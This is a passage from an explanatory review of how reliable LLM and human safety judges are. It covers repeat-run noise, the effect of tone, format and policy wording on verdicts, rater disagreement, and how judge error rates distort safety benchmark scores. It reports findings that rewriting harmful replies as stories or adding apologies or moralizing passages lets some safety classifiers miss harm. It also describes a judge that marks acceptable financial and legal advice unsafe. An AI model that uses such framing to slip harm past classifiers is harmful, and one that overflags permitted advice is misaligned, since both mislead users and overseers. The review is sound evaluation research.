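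Running a judge many times measures its agreement with people more precisely but doesn't improve that agreement. Reese and colleagues ran each judge 25 times, and Kimi K2's average kappa was still only 0.56. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most consistent judge in Weng's study, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it marked most financial and legal advice unsafe when their other judges passed it. If a benchmark's designers think such advice is acceptable, repeated runs are unlikely to reveal the problem, because Haiku will probably give the same unwanted verdict nearly every time.

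## What changes a judge's verdict when the harm does not change

To learn more about what a judge is reacting to, researchers take a reply it has already labeled, change one feature that has no bearing on harm, such as tone or layout, and ask for a new verdict. If the verdict changes, the judge may have been relying on that feature. Repeated runs on an unchanged reply can't show which part of it the judge is reacting to, even when the verdict is always the same, as when Claude Haiku marks the same financial advice unsafe on every run.

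### The fixed-content experiment

Some verdicts would have changed anyway, so researchers also send the unaltered text again and subtract:

excess = share of verdicts changed after the edit − share changed on repetition

Suppose a tester adds an apology to 500 replies, and 45 of the judge's verdicts (9%) change. When she sends the original replies again, 20 verdicts (4%) change. Only the difference, 5 percentage points, is evidence that the apology had an effect. If another judge changes 6% of its verdicts after the apology and none when it sees the original replies again, the difference is 6 points. The apology affects this judge more, even though fewer of its verdicts changed.

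The same reversal occurred when Weng and colleagues reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning. GPT-5.4-mini changed about 8% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 4%. But GPT-5.4-mini is also much less consistent than Haiku when the policy stays the same, so the rewording itself affected Haiku more.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) point out in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that the excess is slightly too low for an inconsistent judge, because a random change can undo one that the edit caused. If an edit would reverse 10% of verdicts and each verdict also has a 5% chance of reversing at random, 14% will change. Subtracting the 5% gives an excess of 9 points instead of 10.

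The subtraction also assumes that the edit doesn't make the judge less consistent. In *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself over three runs on 0.5% of the original replies, but on 3.3% after the researchers put a short ethical reflection in front of harmful ones. Testers can guard against this by running the edited version several times too and using the majority verdict.

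Whether a feature is irrelevant to harm depends on the rubric. Under the AILuminate standard, a disclaimer makes health advice acceptable, so a judge should change its verdict when a tester adds one. In the reply to the man with the racing heart, the third rater objected specifically to the soothing tone. The experiment is easiest to interpret for dangerous instructions, because they are equally usable in any tone.

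### Style and tone

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 responses, half of which a majority of three people had labeled harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as news and as stories. A human annotator then labeled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and agreement between the two sets was at least 0.99 for every style. The table shows how four trained classifiers did on the originals and on the stories.

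| Classifier | Harmful responses missed: original | As stories | Harmless responses flagged: original | As stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

On the stories, the miss rate rose by 0.24 for the HarmBench classifier, 0.20 for ShieldGemma and 0.10 for WildGuard. (The 0.12 that the paper's text gives for WildGuard is its miss rate on the stories, not the increase.) These three classifiers also flagged fewer harmless stories, so part of the change is a general tendency to flag less of anything that reads like fiction. The HarmBench classifier flagged 55 of the originals and 39 of the stories. Bullet points made all four classifiers slightly more accurate.

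WildGuard's increase comes from only five of the 50 harmful responses. The rewriting model may also have occasionally dropped a useful detail without changing the human's yes/no label. Eiras and colleagues didn't subtract the verdict changes that occur when a judge is rerun on the same response, but trained classifiers tend to be very consistent, so random changes are unlikely to explain a rise of 0.24.

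Zhou and colleagues avoided the rewriting problem by leaving every reply intact and adding a fixed passage before or after it. They used 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals. Passages that only changed the tone, such as a moralizing ending, reversed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, compared with 0.5% and 0.3% when the same judgments were repeated. No other LLM judge reversed more than 0.6%. Passages that also made a new claim had about three times as much effect on GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a classifier that reasons from a written policy, never changed more verdicts than it did when judgments were repeated.

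Some verdicts changed for the better. When a disclaimer was added to the start of harmful replies, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught ten that it had previously passed and passed none that it had previously caught. A count of changed verdicts therefore also needs to show how many became correct and how many became wrong.

GPT-4o-mini's instructions already told it to judge content, not tone. When Zhou and colleagues gave it a shorter rubric that asked only whether specific, convincing and actionable harmful content was present, the largest effect they had found on this judge fell about tenfold.

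Tone matters more when a judge chooses the safer of two responses. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges. In one test, each judge compared a response with a copy that opened with an apology for not being able to answer. Judges could declare a tie, which was the correct answer. GPT-4 Turbo called the apologetic copy safer 98% of the time, the highest rate of any judge. GPT-4o had a net preference of 83% for the apology, Command R Plus had almost no preference, and Command R preferred the version without the apology.

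The 98% measures how a judge breaks a tie, not how much harm an apology can outweigh. In the other test, the two responses came from different models, and the researchers added the apology to all of one model's responses. That model's win rate rose by at most 15 points, because most pairs differed in ways that mattered more. Swapping the order of the two responses had a larger effect, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Longer wording changed win rates by at most 2 points, and a made-up source usually counted against a response.

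When judges repeated the evaluation, they changed up to 5.7% of their individual votes, but win rates moved by no more than 0.6 points, too little for random changes to explain the effects of apologies and order. Judges that agreed more with people were not reliably more resistant to these effects. A panel of three judges, chosen partly because two of them favored opposite positions, was steadier than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected it somewhat.

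### The wording of the policy

Weng and colleagues changed the policy instead of the reply. They kept a reworded policy only if three people agreed that it matched the original in six respects, including its scope, its exceptions and how much risk it allowed. As a control, they switched between a strict and a lenient policy, which should change verdicts.

| Judge | Changed on repetition | Excess after rewording, all cases | Excess, clear cases only (95% interval) | Changed from strict to lenient |
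|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% (0.2 to 5.3) | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 3.3% (1.3 to 5.6) | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 3.7% (0.7 to 6.9) | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.5% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | – | 59.0% |

On clear cases, three of the four smaller judges changed about 3% to 4% of their verdicts because of wording alone. The fourth, Gemini, changed 6.5%, leaving out cases where software couldn't read its answer. If those count as changes, the figure is 21.5% (17.4 to 25.6). The most disruptive rewording for Haiku (6.4% excess) and DeepSeek (9.1% excess) moved the policy's exceptions from the middle of the text to the front.

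Weng and colleagues found that switching to the lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, several times as many as any rewording that kept the meaning the same. All but one of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe, so the judges were clearly responding to what the policy said. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react to meaningless and meaningful changes with "comparable strength".

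It is less certain whether the judges changed the right verdicts. The researchers drew half their main sample from cases where strict and lenient human labels differ. If the 200 cases in this test had the same mix, a perfect judge would have changed about half its verdicts, so DeepSeek probably changed too many and Haiku too few.

Results for one policy may not hold for another. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four smaller judges to rewording under the main policy, but the most sensitive under a policy with a different structure.

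Alloula and colleagues made larger changes to the policy. Under one version, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral information about a sensitive topic was unsafe, so a request for self-harm support services would count as a violation. The new policies should have changed more than 15% of verdicts on 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, but the 13 judges changed only about 5% on average.

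The judges were also about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one. This doesn't prove that they ignored the standard policy, because it resembles the ones AI companies use in training, so a judge that followed it faithfully would be about as accurate without it. The altered policies are a better test of whether judges follow the policy they are given, and accuracy fell by up to 0.15 on those.

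The judges had apparently understood the new definitions. When Alloula and colleagues removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the same items into categories 1 and 2 by the same rules, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most judges also made no mistakes under an absurd policy that counted only ball sports as unsafe. But the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% of cases wrong when that policy required them to call seriously harmful items "safe". Their developers may have intended this, since a judge would be easy to misuse if anyone could persuade it to abandon its standards.

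### Ignoring the rubric or reading it differently

A judge that ignores the rubric will look reliable when testers reword the rubric, because its verdicts won't change. Testers can detect the problem only by changing what the rubric requires and checking whether the right verdicts change. A judge that interprets the rubric differently than the writer intended will respond to such a change, but it may put the boundary between harmful and harmless in the wrong place or give too much weight to where a clause appears.

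Weng's judges mostly fit the second description and Alloula's were closer to the first, probably largely because the policies changed in different ways. Weng's lenient policy covered the same risks and was only more tolerant, while Alloula's policies contradicted what judges had learned about whole topics. The same judge may follow a rubric on ordinary questions of degree but fall back on its training when the rubric is unusual.

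The distinction affects the remedy. If adding a sentence to the rubric that permits financial and legal advice changed Claude Haiku's verdicts on such advice, Haiku had only interpreted an unclear rubric differently from the other judges, and clearer wording would be enough. If the verdicts stayed the same, the testers would need neutral category labels or another judge.

### Which effects persist in the newest judges

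Testers can run many of these experiments on their own judge with free software from the research organization RAND, described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). The software changes the spacing of replies, paraphrases them, and makes them longer or shorter. It also resends some replies unchanged and rewrites others so that the correct label is reversed, which catches a judge that gives every reply the same verdict. A person can check each new version before it goes to the judge.

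Dev and colleagues tried the software on four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows the judges' average rate of giving the expected label on two sets of safety-related replies. One of the sets, FORTRESS, covers threats to national security and public safety.

| Version of the reply | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, sent again | 68% | 83% |
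| Different spacing (three versions) | 50% to 62% | 73% to 83% |
| Paraphrase | 72% | 58% |
| Longer | 77% | 65% |

The paraphrase score on HarmBench was 72%, compared with 68% for unchanged replies, so it does not show that paraphrasing changes verdicts. Spacing seems to affect verdicts on HarmBench, while paraphrasing and length seem to affect them on FORTRESS. But each test used only about ten original replies, so one or two verdicts can move a judge's score by 10 points or more. The scores also count a judge as failing when it was wrong about the original reply and gave the same wrong verdict on the altered one. The software is more useful than these first results, provided testers use many more replies and themselves subtract the verdict changes that occur when a judge is rerun on the same reply.

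The order of answers has little effect on newer models' verdicts. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues had two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, choose the better of two answers. The excess from swapping the answers was 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for the 2026 judges.

The 2026 judges' reactions to emotional tone and citations had not weakened, and they also marked answers down for padding. On questions with a definite answer, they picked the better response 94% to 98% of the time, but only 77% to 84% of the time after the researchers padded a response or gave it an emotional tone.

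These were judgments of quality, where tone and length may legitimately matter, so the effect on harm judgments could be smaller. The rewriting may also have made some answers less clear. Some rewrites for emotional tone changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, possibly because some altered more than the tone. Judges may also have been right to distrust the citations, since they were invented.

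For safety policies, the evidence on the strongest models is encouraging but limited. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable judge in Weng's study, changed no more verdicts when the policy was reworded than when the same wording was repeated. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", mainly because 31% of its changes occurred on clear cases under equivalent wording. But since rewording produced no more changes than repetition, those changes are probably random and are little evidence about the model's sensitivity to wording.

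Model judges still change their verdicts at random often enough to hide small effects. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on safety and other tasks where judges were likely to be uncertain. Repeating the prompt, adding a meaningless string of characters and swapping the order of two arguments changed between 2% and 9% of verdicts on average, depending on the model.

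### Whether the same features sway people

In the harm experiments, human labels hardly changed. The annotator in Eiras's study gave the stories almost exactly the same labels as the originals, and Zhou's two annotators found that the added passages never changed a reply's content. But these people read carefully for content, and one of Zhou's annotators was a researcher on the study. A crowdworker who spends two minutes reading a conversation and answering 16 questions might well react differently.

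Similar features also sway people's judgments of quality. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues) found that fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and LLM judges, according to Lukassen and colleagues. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that people preferred more assertive answers, and that an assertive tone distorted their judgments of how many errors an answer contained. Human safety reviewers could likewise judge an overconfident chatbot too leniently, although neither study tested harm labels.

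The design of the task also affects people's verdicts. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compares five versions of a form for labeling tweets as hateful or offensive. The version changed the share of tweets that American crowdworkers put in each category. One suggested reason is that people look harder for differences between two categories when they consider both at once. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) describes a similar test of seven language models, which labeled 3,000 of these tweets under twelve task designs.

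To adapt the LLM experiment for people, researchers could randomly assign each rater to see either the plain or the altered version of a reply, because a rater who sees both may remember her first answer. They could give both versions to the LLM judges under the same rubric, then compare how much the share of "harmful" labels changes for people and for LLMs. With enough raters, careless mistakes would largely average out, and a difference between the two groups of raters would show how much the style had affected them.

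## When disagreement is information and when it is error

If three of ten raters call a reply harmful, they may have misread it, or they may have noticed something the other seven missed. The labels are the same in either case, so to find out which happened, researchers start by splitting each rating into parts.

### The parts of a rating

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe score four chatbot replies for harm from 0 to 10.

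| Reply | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to track an ex-partner's phone | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Soothes the man with the racing heart | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Gives safer-use advice to a drug user | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Mocks a user's poem | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Ana's scores average one point above the overall mean of 5 and Chloe's average one point below it, a difference in leniency. If the raters differed only in leniency, Chloe would have given the soothing reply a 5, one point below its average of 6, and the safer-use advice a 3. She gave them 7 and 1. Differences between the replies account for 75% of the total squared deviation from 5, and leniency accounts for 10%. The remaining 15% comes from deviations that neither explains, like Chloe's on these two replies.

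The model behind this is

score = μ + reply + rater + (reply × rater) + noise

Here μ is the overall average, the reply term is how far a reply's average lies from μ, and the rater term is the rater's leniency. The reply × rater term, called an interaction, is one person's lasting reaction to one reply. Noise is whatever would change if the same person scored the same reply again. With only one score per person and reply, as in DICES, we can't separate the interaction from the noise. If Chloe rescores the replies in two weeks and again gives 7 and 1, her leftovers are mostly interaction, but if she gives 5 and 3, they were probably noise.

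As with the ICC, averaging over k raters divides the variance of the last three terms by k, but only the noise cancels out, leaving the scores the raters meant to give. Leniency settles at the population's usual strictness, and interactions blend differing judgments into one score. If half the public would give the safer-use advice a 1 and the other half a 6, the average of a thousand people will be very close to 3.5, a score none of them would give. Jafari and colleagues make this objection to averaging their psychiatrists' scores, and they call averaging a policy choice because it determines which errors a system makes and who bears the risk.

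Adding more raters doesn't reduce errors that all of them share. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* gives these errors a separate term, for features of an item that mislead everyone.

The same split applies to LLM judges. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges label 141 responses to AILuminate prompts, varying the wording of the instructions and repeating each call. Consistent differences between judges contributed 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and differences in how they reacted to particular responses contributed another 16.7%. Noise between repeated calls was a large part of the variance in single verdicts, but it averaged out over so many responses and calls, contributing under 0.5% of the variance in the average score. The exact shares are uncertain with only three judges,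 but the judge-related terms still made up 68% to 83% of the variance when Messing left out any one judge.

Messing recommends recalibrating or removing a judge whose average is far from the others', and reading individual cases when the interaction is large. The first recommendation needs some care because the outlying judge may be right. Messing acknowledges that only comparison with trusted labels can show which judge is accurate.

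### Telling a considered view from a mistake

The most direct test is still to ask the same person again after a delay. This suits subjective questions because, as *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) explains, people needn't agree on the best ice cream flavor, but each of them should be consistent. Researchers rarely do it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported test-retest reliability.

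*From Ground Truth to Measurement* analyzes a dataset that comes close to such a test. Four people labeled how the second sentence in each of 500 pairs related to the first, and explained each label. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. Under the published model, a typical label had about an 18% chance of differing from the consensus, but a typical rater rejected only about 7% of their own labels. Raters therefore seem to have meant many of the labels that differed from the consensus. On ambiguous pairs, the odds of differing from the consensus were nine times as high, while the odds of a rater rejecting their own label were about a third lower.

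These results come from judgments about sentences, not about harm, and the contrast for ambiguous pairs is partly circular because the researchers used the same annotations to identify those pairs. Annotators also find it easier to approve an explanation they once wrote than to reach the same label again from scratch.

A rater can also repeat a mistake, so the next test is whether something about the raters predicts their verdicts. Age, gender and ethnicity predicted very little in DICES. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked instead for the rule each DICES rater seemed to follow. They had a language model mark which features from a long list appeared in each conversation, such as a false claim by the user or a change of subject by the chatbot. They then fitted a simple model of the form "unsafe if these features occur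 together" to each rater's labels and compared it with one fitted to the experts' labels.

Some raters marked conversations unsafe because of what the user had said, although the instructions told them to judge only the chatbot's reply. Because they made this mistake consistently, a retest would not have exposed it. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject without challenging a harmful remark, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about one. The experts had labeled these replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them, so the raters' view was defensible.

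The method can miss a lot. When Oesterling and colleagues tried it on five LLM judges, the fitted models reproduced 71% to 83% of the judges' labels on new items, and the if-then rules caught only 47% to 78% of the items that a judge had flagged. A rater may therefore have followed a rule even when the method finds none. Some of the reported differences between groups each come from a single conversation. In one, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, and college-educated raters objected more than the others.

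Testers can also rewrite the rubric and see whether the disagreement disappears. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups and had everyone label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not (*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*).

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
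| Whether the post meets a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Whether it meets the criteria in detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. The short definition produced no more agreement than asking for a personal opinion, so the many safety rubrics that are only a sentence or two long may not help much either. Judging from the published figures, the labels split roughly four or five to one in all three groups, so the detailed guidelines didn't raise agreement just by pushing nearly every tweet into one category.

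However, the rise to 0.78 doesn't show that the earlier disagreement was error. Raters who follow a rule they dislike will agree with each other but keep their own opinions. Testers can check for this by asking raters whether each reply breaks the rule and whether they personally consider it harmful. If agreement rises only on the first question, the rubric has standardized the labels without changing anyone's mind.

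Disagreement that remains after a rubric is improved isn't necessarily principled either. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) reports a study in which researchers refined their guidelines on about 50 pilot samples before five people labeled each item. All five gave different labels only about 1% of the time, which the paper presents as evidence that unclear guidelines were not the main cause of the remaining disagreement. But five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only 3.8% of the time, and a vague rule is more likely to split raters between two readings than among five. The 1% figure therefore can't rule out vagueness.

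Finally, new information may change raters' judgments. The HealthBench physicians split about twice as often on cases with missing context or ambiguous wording as on cases without them. If testers told every rater that the man with the racing heart had seen three doctors that month, some who had passed the soothing reply might now flag it, which would suggest that the original disagreement was about the facts. Testers should give each rater the new fact privately and in writing, because a group discussion also exerts social pressure. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) cites a study in which raters disagreed on more than half of the cases when identifying Parkinson's disease, and even structured group deliberation could not completely remove the disagreement.

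### Many perspectives or one policy

Cabitza and colleagues defend perspectivism, the view that datasets should preserve raters' differing judgments. The best-known early statement of this view is *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015). Aroyo and Welty asked crowdworkers which medical relation a sentence expressed. One sentence reported that people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus because antibiotics were in short supply. A reader who thinks about why the shortage mattered will say the sentence expresses that antibiotics treat typhus, and a more literal reader will say it doesn't. Aroyo and Welty argue that this disagreement is useful because it shows the sentence is unclear, whereas a majority label would make it look as clear as any other.

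They also dispute that detailed guidelines help. In their experience, such rules remove disagreement without improving the data, because annotators have to choose answers they don't believe. One set of guidelines required annotators to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in the capital, based on a sentence saying she had gone somewhere else to get away from it.

Cabitza and colleagues distinguish weak perspectivism, in which researchers collect many judgments but still combine them into one label, from strong perspectivism, in which they keep every judgment through training and evaluation. To show that majority labels can represent people badly, they describe 13 experts who read 427 radiological images, none of whom matched the majority more than 89% of the time. This is weak evidence, because 13 experts who held the same view but erred on a tenth or more of the images would produce much the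 same result. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review five years of such research and also reject treating disagreement as technical noise.

The opposing argument is that a deployed chatbot either gives the safer-use advice or doesn't, and a company that trains it on contradictory labels will have trouble predicting which. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend "prescriptive" labeling when a company wants a model to apply its content policy. Under this approach, each disagreement means either that a rater misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need revising. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the idea with methods borrowed from law. It revises ambiguous rules until they produce less disagreement and limits how a model may interpret them.

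Perspectivists can reply that someone still has to write the policy, and that a clear rule may only hide whose opinion it contains. Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying a rule often means taking a side. For example, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a teacher may quote a slur, and whoever settles it makes a moral choice. Röttger and colleagues concede that writing rules this way can disregard minority beliefs. But they answer that people can at least read a written rule and object to it, which is much harder with a belief that exists only as thousands of majority votes.

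They also object on practical grounds that if raters are free to apply their own views, researchers can't easily distinguish a dissenter from someone who wasn't paying attention, and may need dozens or hundreds of raters per item to represent a population. Cabitza and colleagues accept both points, listing cost as a drawback of perspectivism and separating subjectivity from error as an unsolved problem. Perspectivists don't defend every dissenting label, either. Aroyo and Welty first set aside unclear sentences so that workers aren't penalized for being given hard ones, then reject workers who consistently disagree with both the crowd and every other individual worker.

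The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a single policy can depend on how opinions divide. A company could decide to withhold any reply that more than a fifth of its users would consider harmful. That rule is consistent, but applying it requires knowing how many users hold that view. Röttger and colleagues consider both kinds of labeling legitimate and object mainly to datasets built without choosing either. Disagreement is a defect to fix when the question is whether a reply breaks a written rule, but it is part of the answer when the question is whether people would find the reply harmful. Testers labeled the racing-heart reply by majority vote under a one-sentence rubric, which does not answer either question well.

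### Ways to keep the minority verdict

The simplest method is to store the whole distribution of labels, as Aroyo and colleagues did for DICES. If three of ten raters call a reply harmful, developers can train a classifier to output 0.3 instead of "safe". Ten raters give only a rough estimate, since a 3–7 split is compatible with anything from about 11% to 60% of the wider population calling the reply harmful. Aroyo and Welty found that their distributions, which covered many possible labels, became stable at about 15 raters per sentence. A distribution also omits who dissented and how firm their judgments were. The same 0.3 can come from a group of ten in which three would always call the reply harmful and seven never would, or from ten undecided people who would each do so 30% of the time.

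Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, addressed the question of who dissented by modeling every rater separately. They used 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had scored for toxicity from 0 to 4. The 17,280 raters had also answered questions about traits such as race, gender and politics. The method has four steps:

1. A model learns from each person's past scores and traits, and predicts the score that person would give a new comment, much as a film service predicts a viewer's rating.
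2. The operator decides who should sit on a jury of, say, twelve. An operator might reserve four seats for Black women when a comment is about a Black woman.
3. The software draws raters who fit the description, predicts each one's score and averages the scores.
4. It repeats this with many juries of the same makeup, reports the median jury's verdict and shows how often other juries would have decided differently.

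Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries with 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset would supply by default, and 14% of the classifications changed. The model's predictions for individual jurors were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that predicts one score for everyone.

This is an improvement, but a single point separates "not toxic" from "slightly toxic", so the model will still predict the wrong one for many jurors. Partly for this reason, Gordon and colleagues take the median of many juries, which protects against errors about a few jurors but not against an error about most of them. The 14% shows that the makeup of the jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were better. No juror has read the new comment, so a company that used predicted jurors for chatbot replies would need to ask some of the real people to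 rate replies from time to time.

Jafari and colleagues propose recording the reason for disagreement in advance by having experts state their clinical outlook before rating and storing that outlook with each score. A crisis line could then give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits its callers. The researchers also suggest calculating reliability separately for each dimension and averaging scores only where reliability is adequate. They haven't tested the proposal. A test would need several clinicians per outlook, whereas their own study had only one of each. If the stated outlooks didn't predict scores on new replies, they would be a poor explanation of the disagreement.

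Disagreement can also help decide which replies need a closer look. Jafari and colleagues want items on which experts diverge to trigger human review or more cautious behavior by the chatbot. Small panels will miss many contested replies, however. If 30% of all potential raters would call a reply harmful, a panel of three will be unanimous 37% of the time, and nobody will review the reply.

Software might help by predicting which replies raters will disagree about. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) predicted disagreement from the text alone, and its predictions correlated moderately with the actual spread of ratings. The paper suggests assigning more raters to items likely to divide people and fewer to the rest. However, its models often underestimated disagreement on items that split raters into opposing camps, where extra raters would be most useful.

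### Seven say safe, three say harmful

Testers who need a yes/no label have to choose a rule for combining verdicts. Suppose ten people judge the reply to the man with the racing heart. Seven call it safe, and three, including the only two clinicians, call it harmful.

| Rule | Label | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Safe | A missed harm costs as much as a false alarm |
| Any flag | Harmful | A missed harm costs at least nine times as much |
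| Weighted panel, each clinician counting as four people | Harmful, 9 to 7 | The costs are equal, but clinicians' judgments deserve more weight |
| Statistically clear majority | None, so someone reviews the reply | A review costs less than the risk of a wrong label |

If testers treat the share of "harmful" votes as the probability that a reply is harmful, labeling it harmful is worthwhile when that probability times how bad a miss is exceeds the probability that the reply is harmless times how bad a false alarm is. At 30% "harmful" votes, a miss has to be more than 7/3, or about 2.3, times as bad as a false alarm. The any-flag rule labels a reply harmful on a single vote in ten, which makes sense only if a miss is at least nine times as bad.

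That calculation assumes that the reply is either harmful or not, and that raters sometimes get it wrong. If the reply would instead hurt some users and help others, 30% might be closer to an estimate of the share of users it would hurt, and testers would have to weigh the harm to those users against the benefit to the others.

The any-flag rule also becomes stricter as the panel grows. If each rater wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, independently of the others, a panel of three will flag 14% of them and a panel of ten will flag 40%. A company that added raters to improve its labels would see its chatbot's safety score fall even though the chatbot had not changed.

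Oesterling and colleagues suggest something similar for groups. They add to the majority's model any rule by which a demographic group marks further replies unsafe. This protects people whose objections a majority would outvote, but it can never make a label more lenient. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black raters were more likely to call African American English toxic. In such a case, the outvoted raters might well think a reply is harmless, and the added rules could not change its label to match.

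Weighting changes how much each person's judgment counts, but not the penalty for missing a harmful response. Giving clinicians four votes is reasonable if they are better at recognizing that reassurance can feed anxiety. But expertise doesn't always improve labels. Aroyo and Welty's medical experts were slightly less accurate than the crowd (79% against 81%), and they sometimes marked a relation they knew to be true even though the sentence didn't express it. Cabitza and colleagues mention weighting people by their measured accuracy, possibly with the majority's verdict as the standard. Using that standard would give the least weight to people who often disagree with the majority, whose views perspectivists most want to keep.

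Cabitza and colleagues also describe waiting for a statistically significant majority before settling a label, and recommend at least 12 raters for yes/no questions. By this standard, the panel's 7–3 split does not settle the label, because ten coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. Under the usual 5% threshold, at least nine of the ten would have to agree. The reviewer could then begin by asking the three dissenters what they saw and having all ten judge the reply again a couple of weeks later.

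## How errors in judgment change safety benchmark scores

Safety benchmarks contain too many responses to review each one closely, so an LLM judge usually labels thousands of them and the testers publish the share it flagged. Random changes in its labels between runs mostly average out over that many responses, but a judge that wrongly flags one in twenty harmless responses will keep doing so no matter how many it labels. When a chatbot is fairly safe, these false flags can outnumber the correct ones.

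### From error rates to a published score

Let p be the true share of harmful responses, taking the reference labels as the truth for now. A judge with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp flags a fraction Se of the harmful responses and a fraction 1 − Sp of the harmless ones. The rate it reports is therefore

r = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and labels responses from two chatbots, A and B.

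| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Correct flags, as a share of all responses | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| False flags, as a share of all responses | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Reported harm rate | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 27% | 43% |

The judge's measured rate for A is more than three times the true rate. B's true rate is twice A's, but its measured rate is only 25% higher. A chatbot that gave no harmful responses would still score 5%, so if A's developers eliminated every harmful response, its score would improve by only 1.7 percentage points.

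For very harmful chatbots, the reported rate is too low instead of too high, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The rate is overestimated when p is below (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp), which is one third for this judge, and underestimated when p is above it. For example, an attack that truly succeeds 80% of the time would have a reported success rate of 73%. These errors shrink the measured differences between safe and unsafe chatbots.

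Near the crossover point, where false positives and misses cancel out, a score can be about right even though many labels are wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalog made 8 false positives and 16 misses. These errors partly canceled, so the overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points.

In the example, the judge ranks the two chatbots correctly because it makes mistakes at the same rates on both. But if the judge's specificity is 0.98 on B's responses and still 0.95 on A's, B's reported rate falls to 5.5%, which makes B look safer than A even though B is more harmful.

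Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the report the company published with the model, shows how such a difference could arise. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse these and then add details meant to reduce harm, such as how to make an injection safer. Anthropic calls its grading "deliberately conservative" and says that many of the flagged responses actively discouraged drug use. Under a rubric that permits harm reduction, some of these flags would be false positives. The grader would then have a lower specificity on Fable 5.1 than on a model that simply refuses, and correcting its errors would remove part of the gap.

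False flags distort scores most when a single one is enough to fail a test. Because attackers can try again, some tests allow many attempts and count the attack as a success if the judge flags any response. If the judge's specificity is 0.99 and its errors are independent, a completely harmless model has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of failing a test with 100 attempts. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a specificity of about 0.9995.

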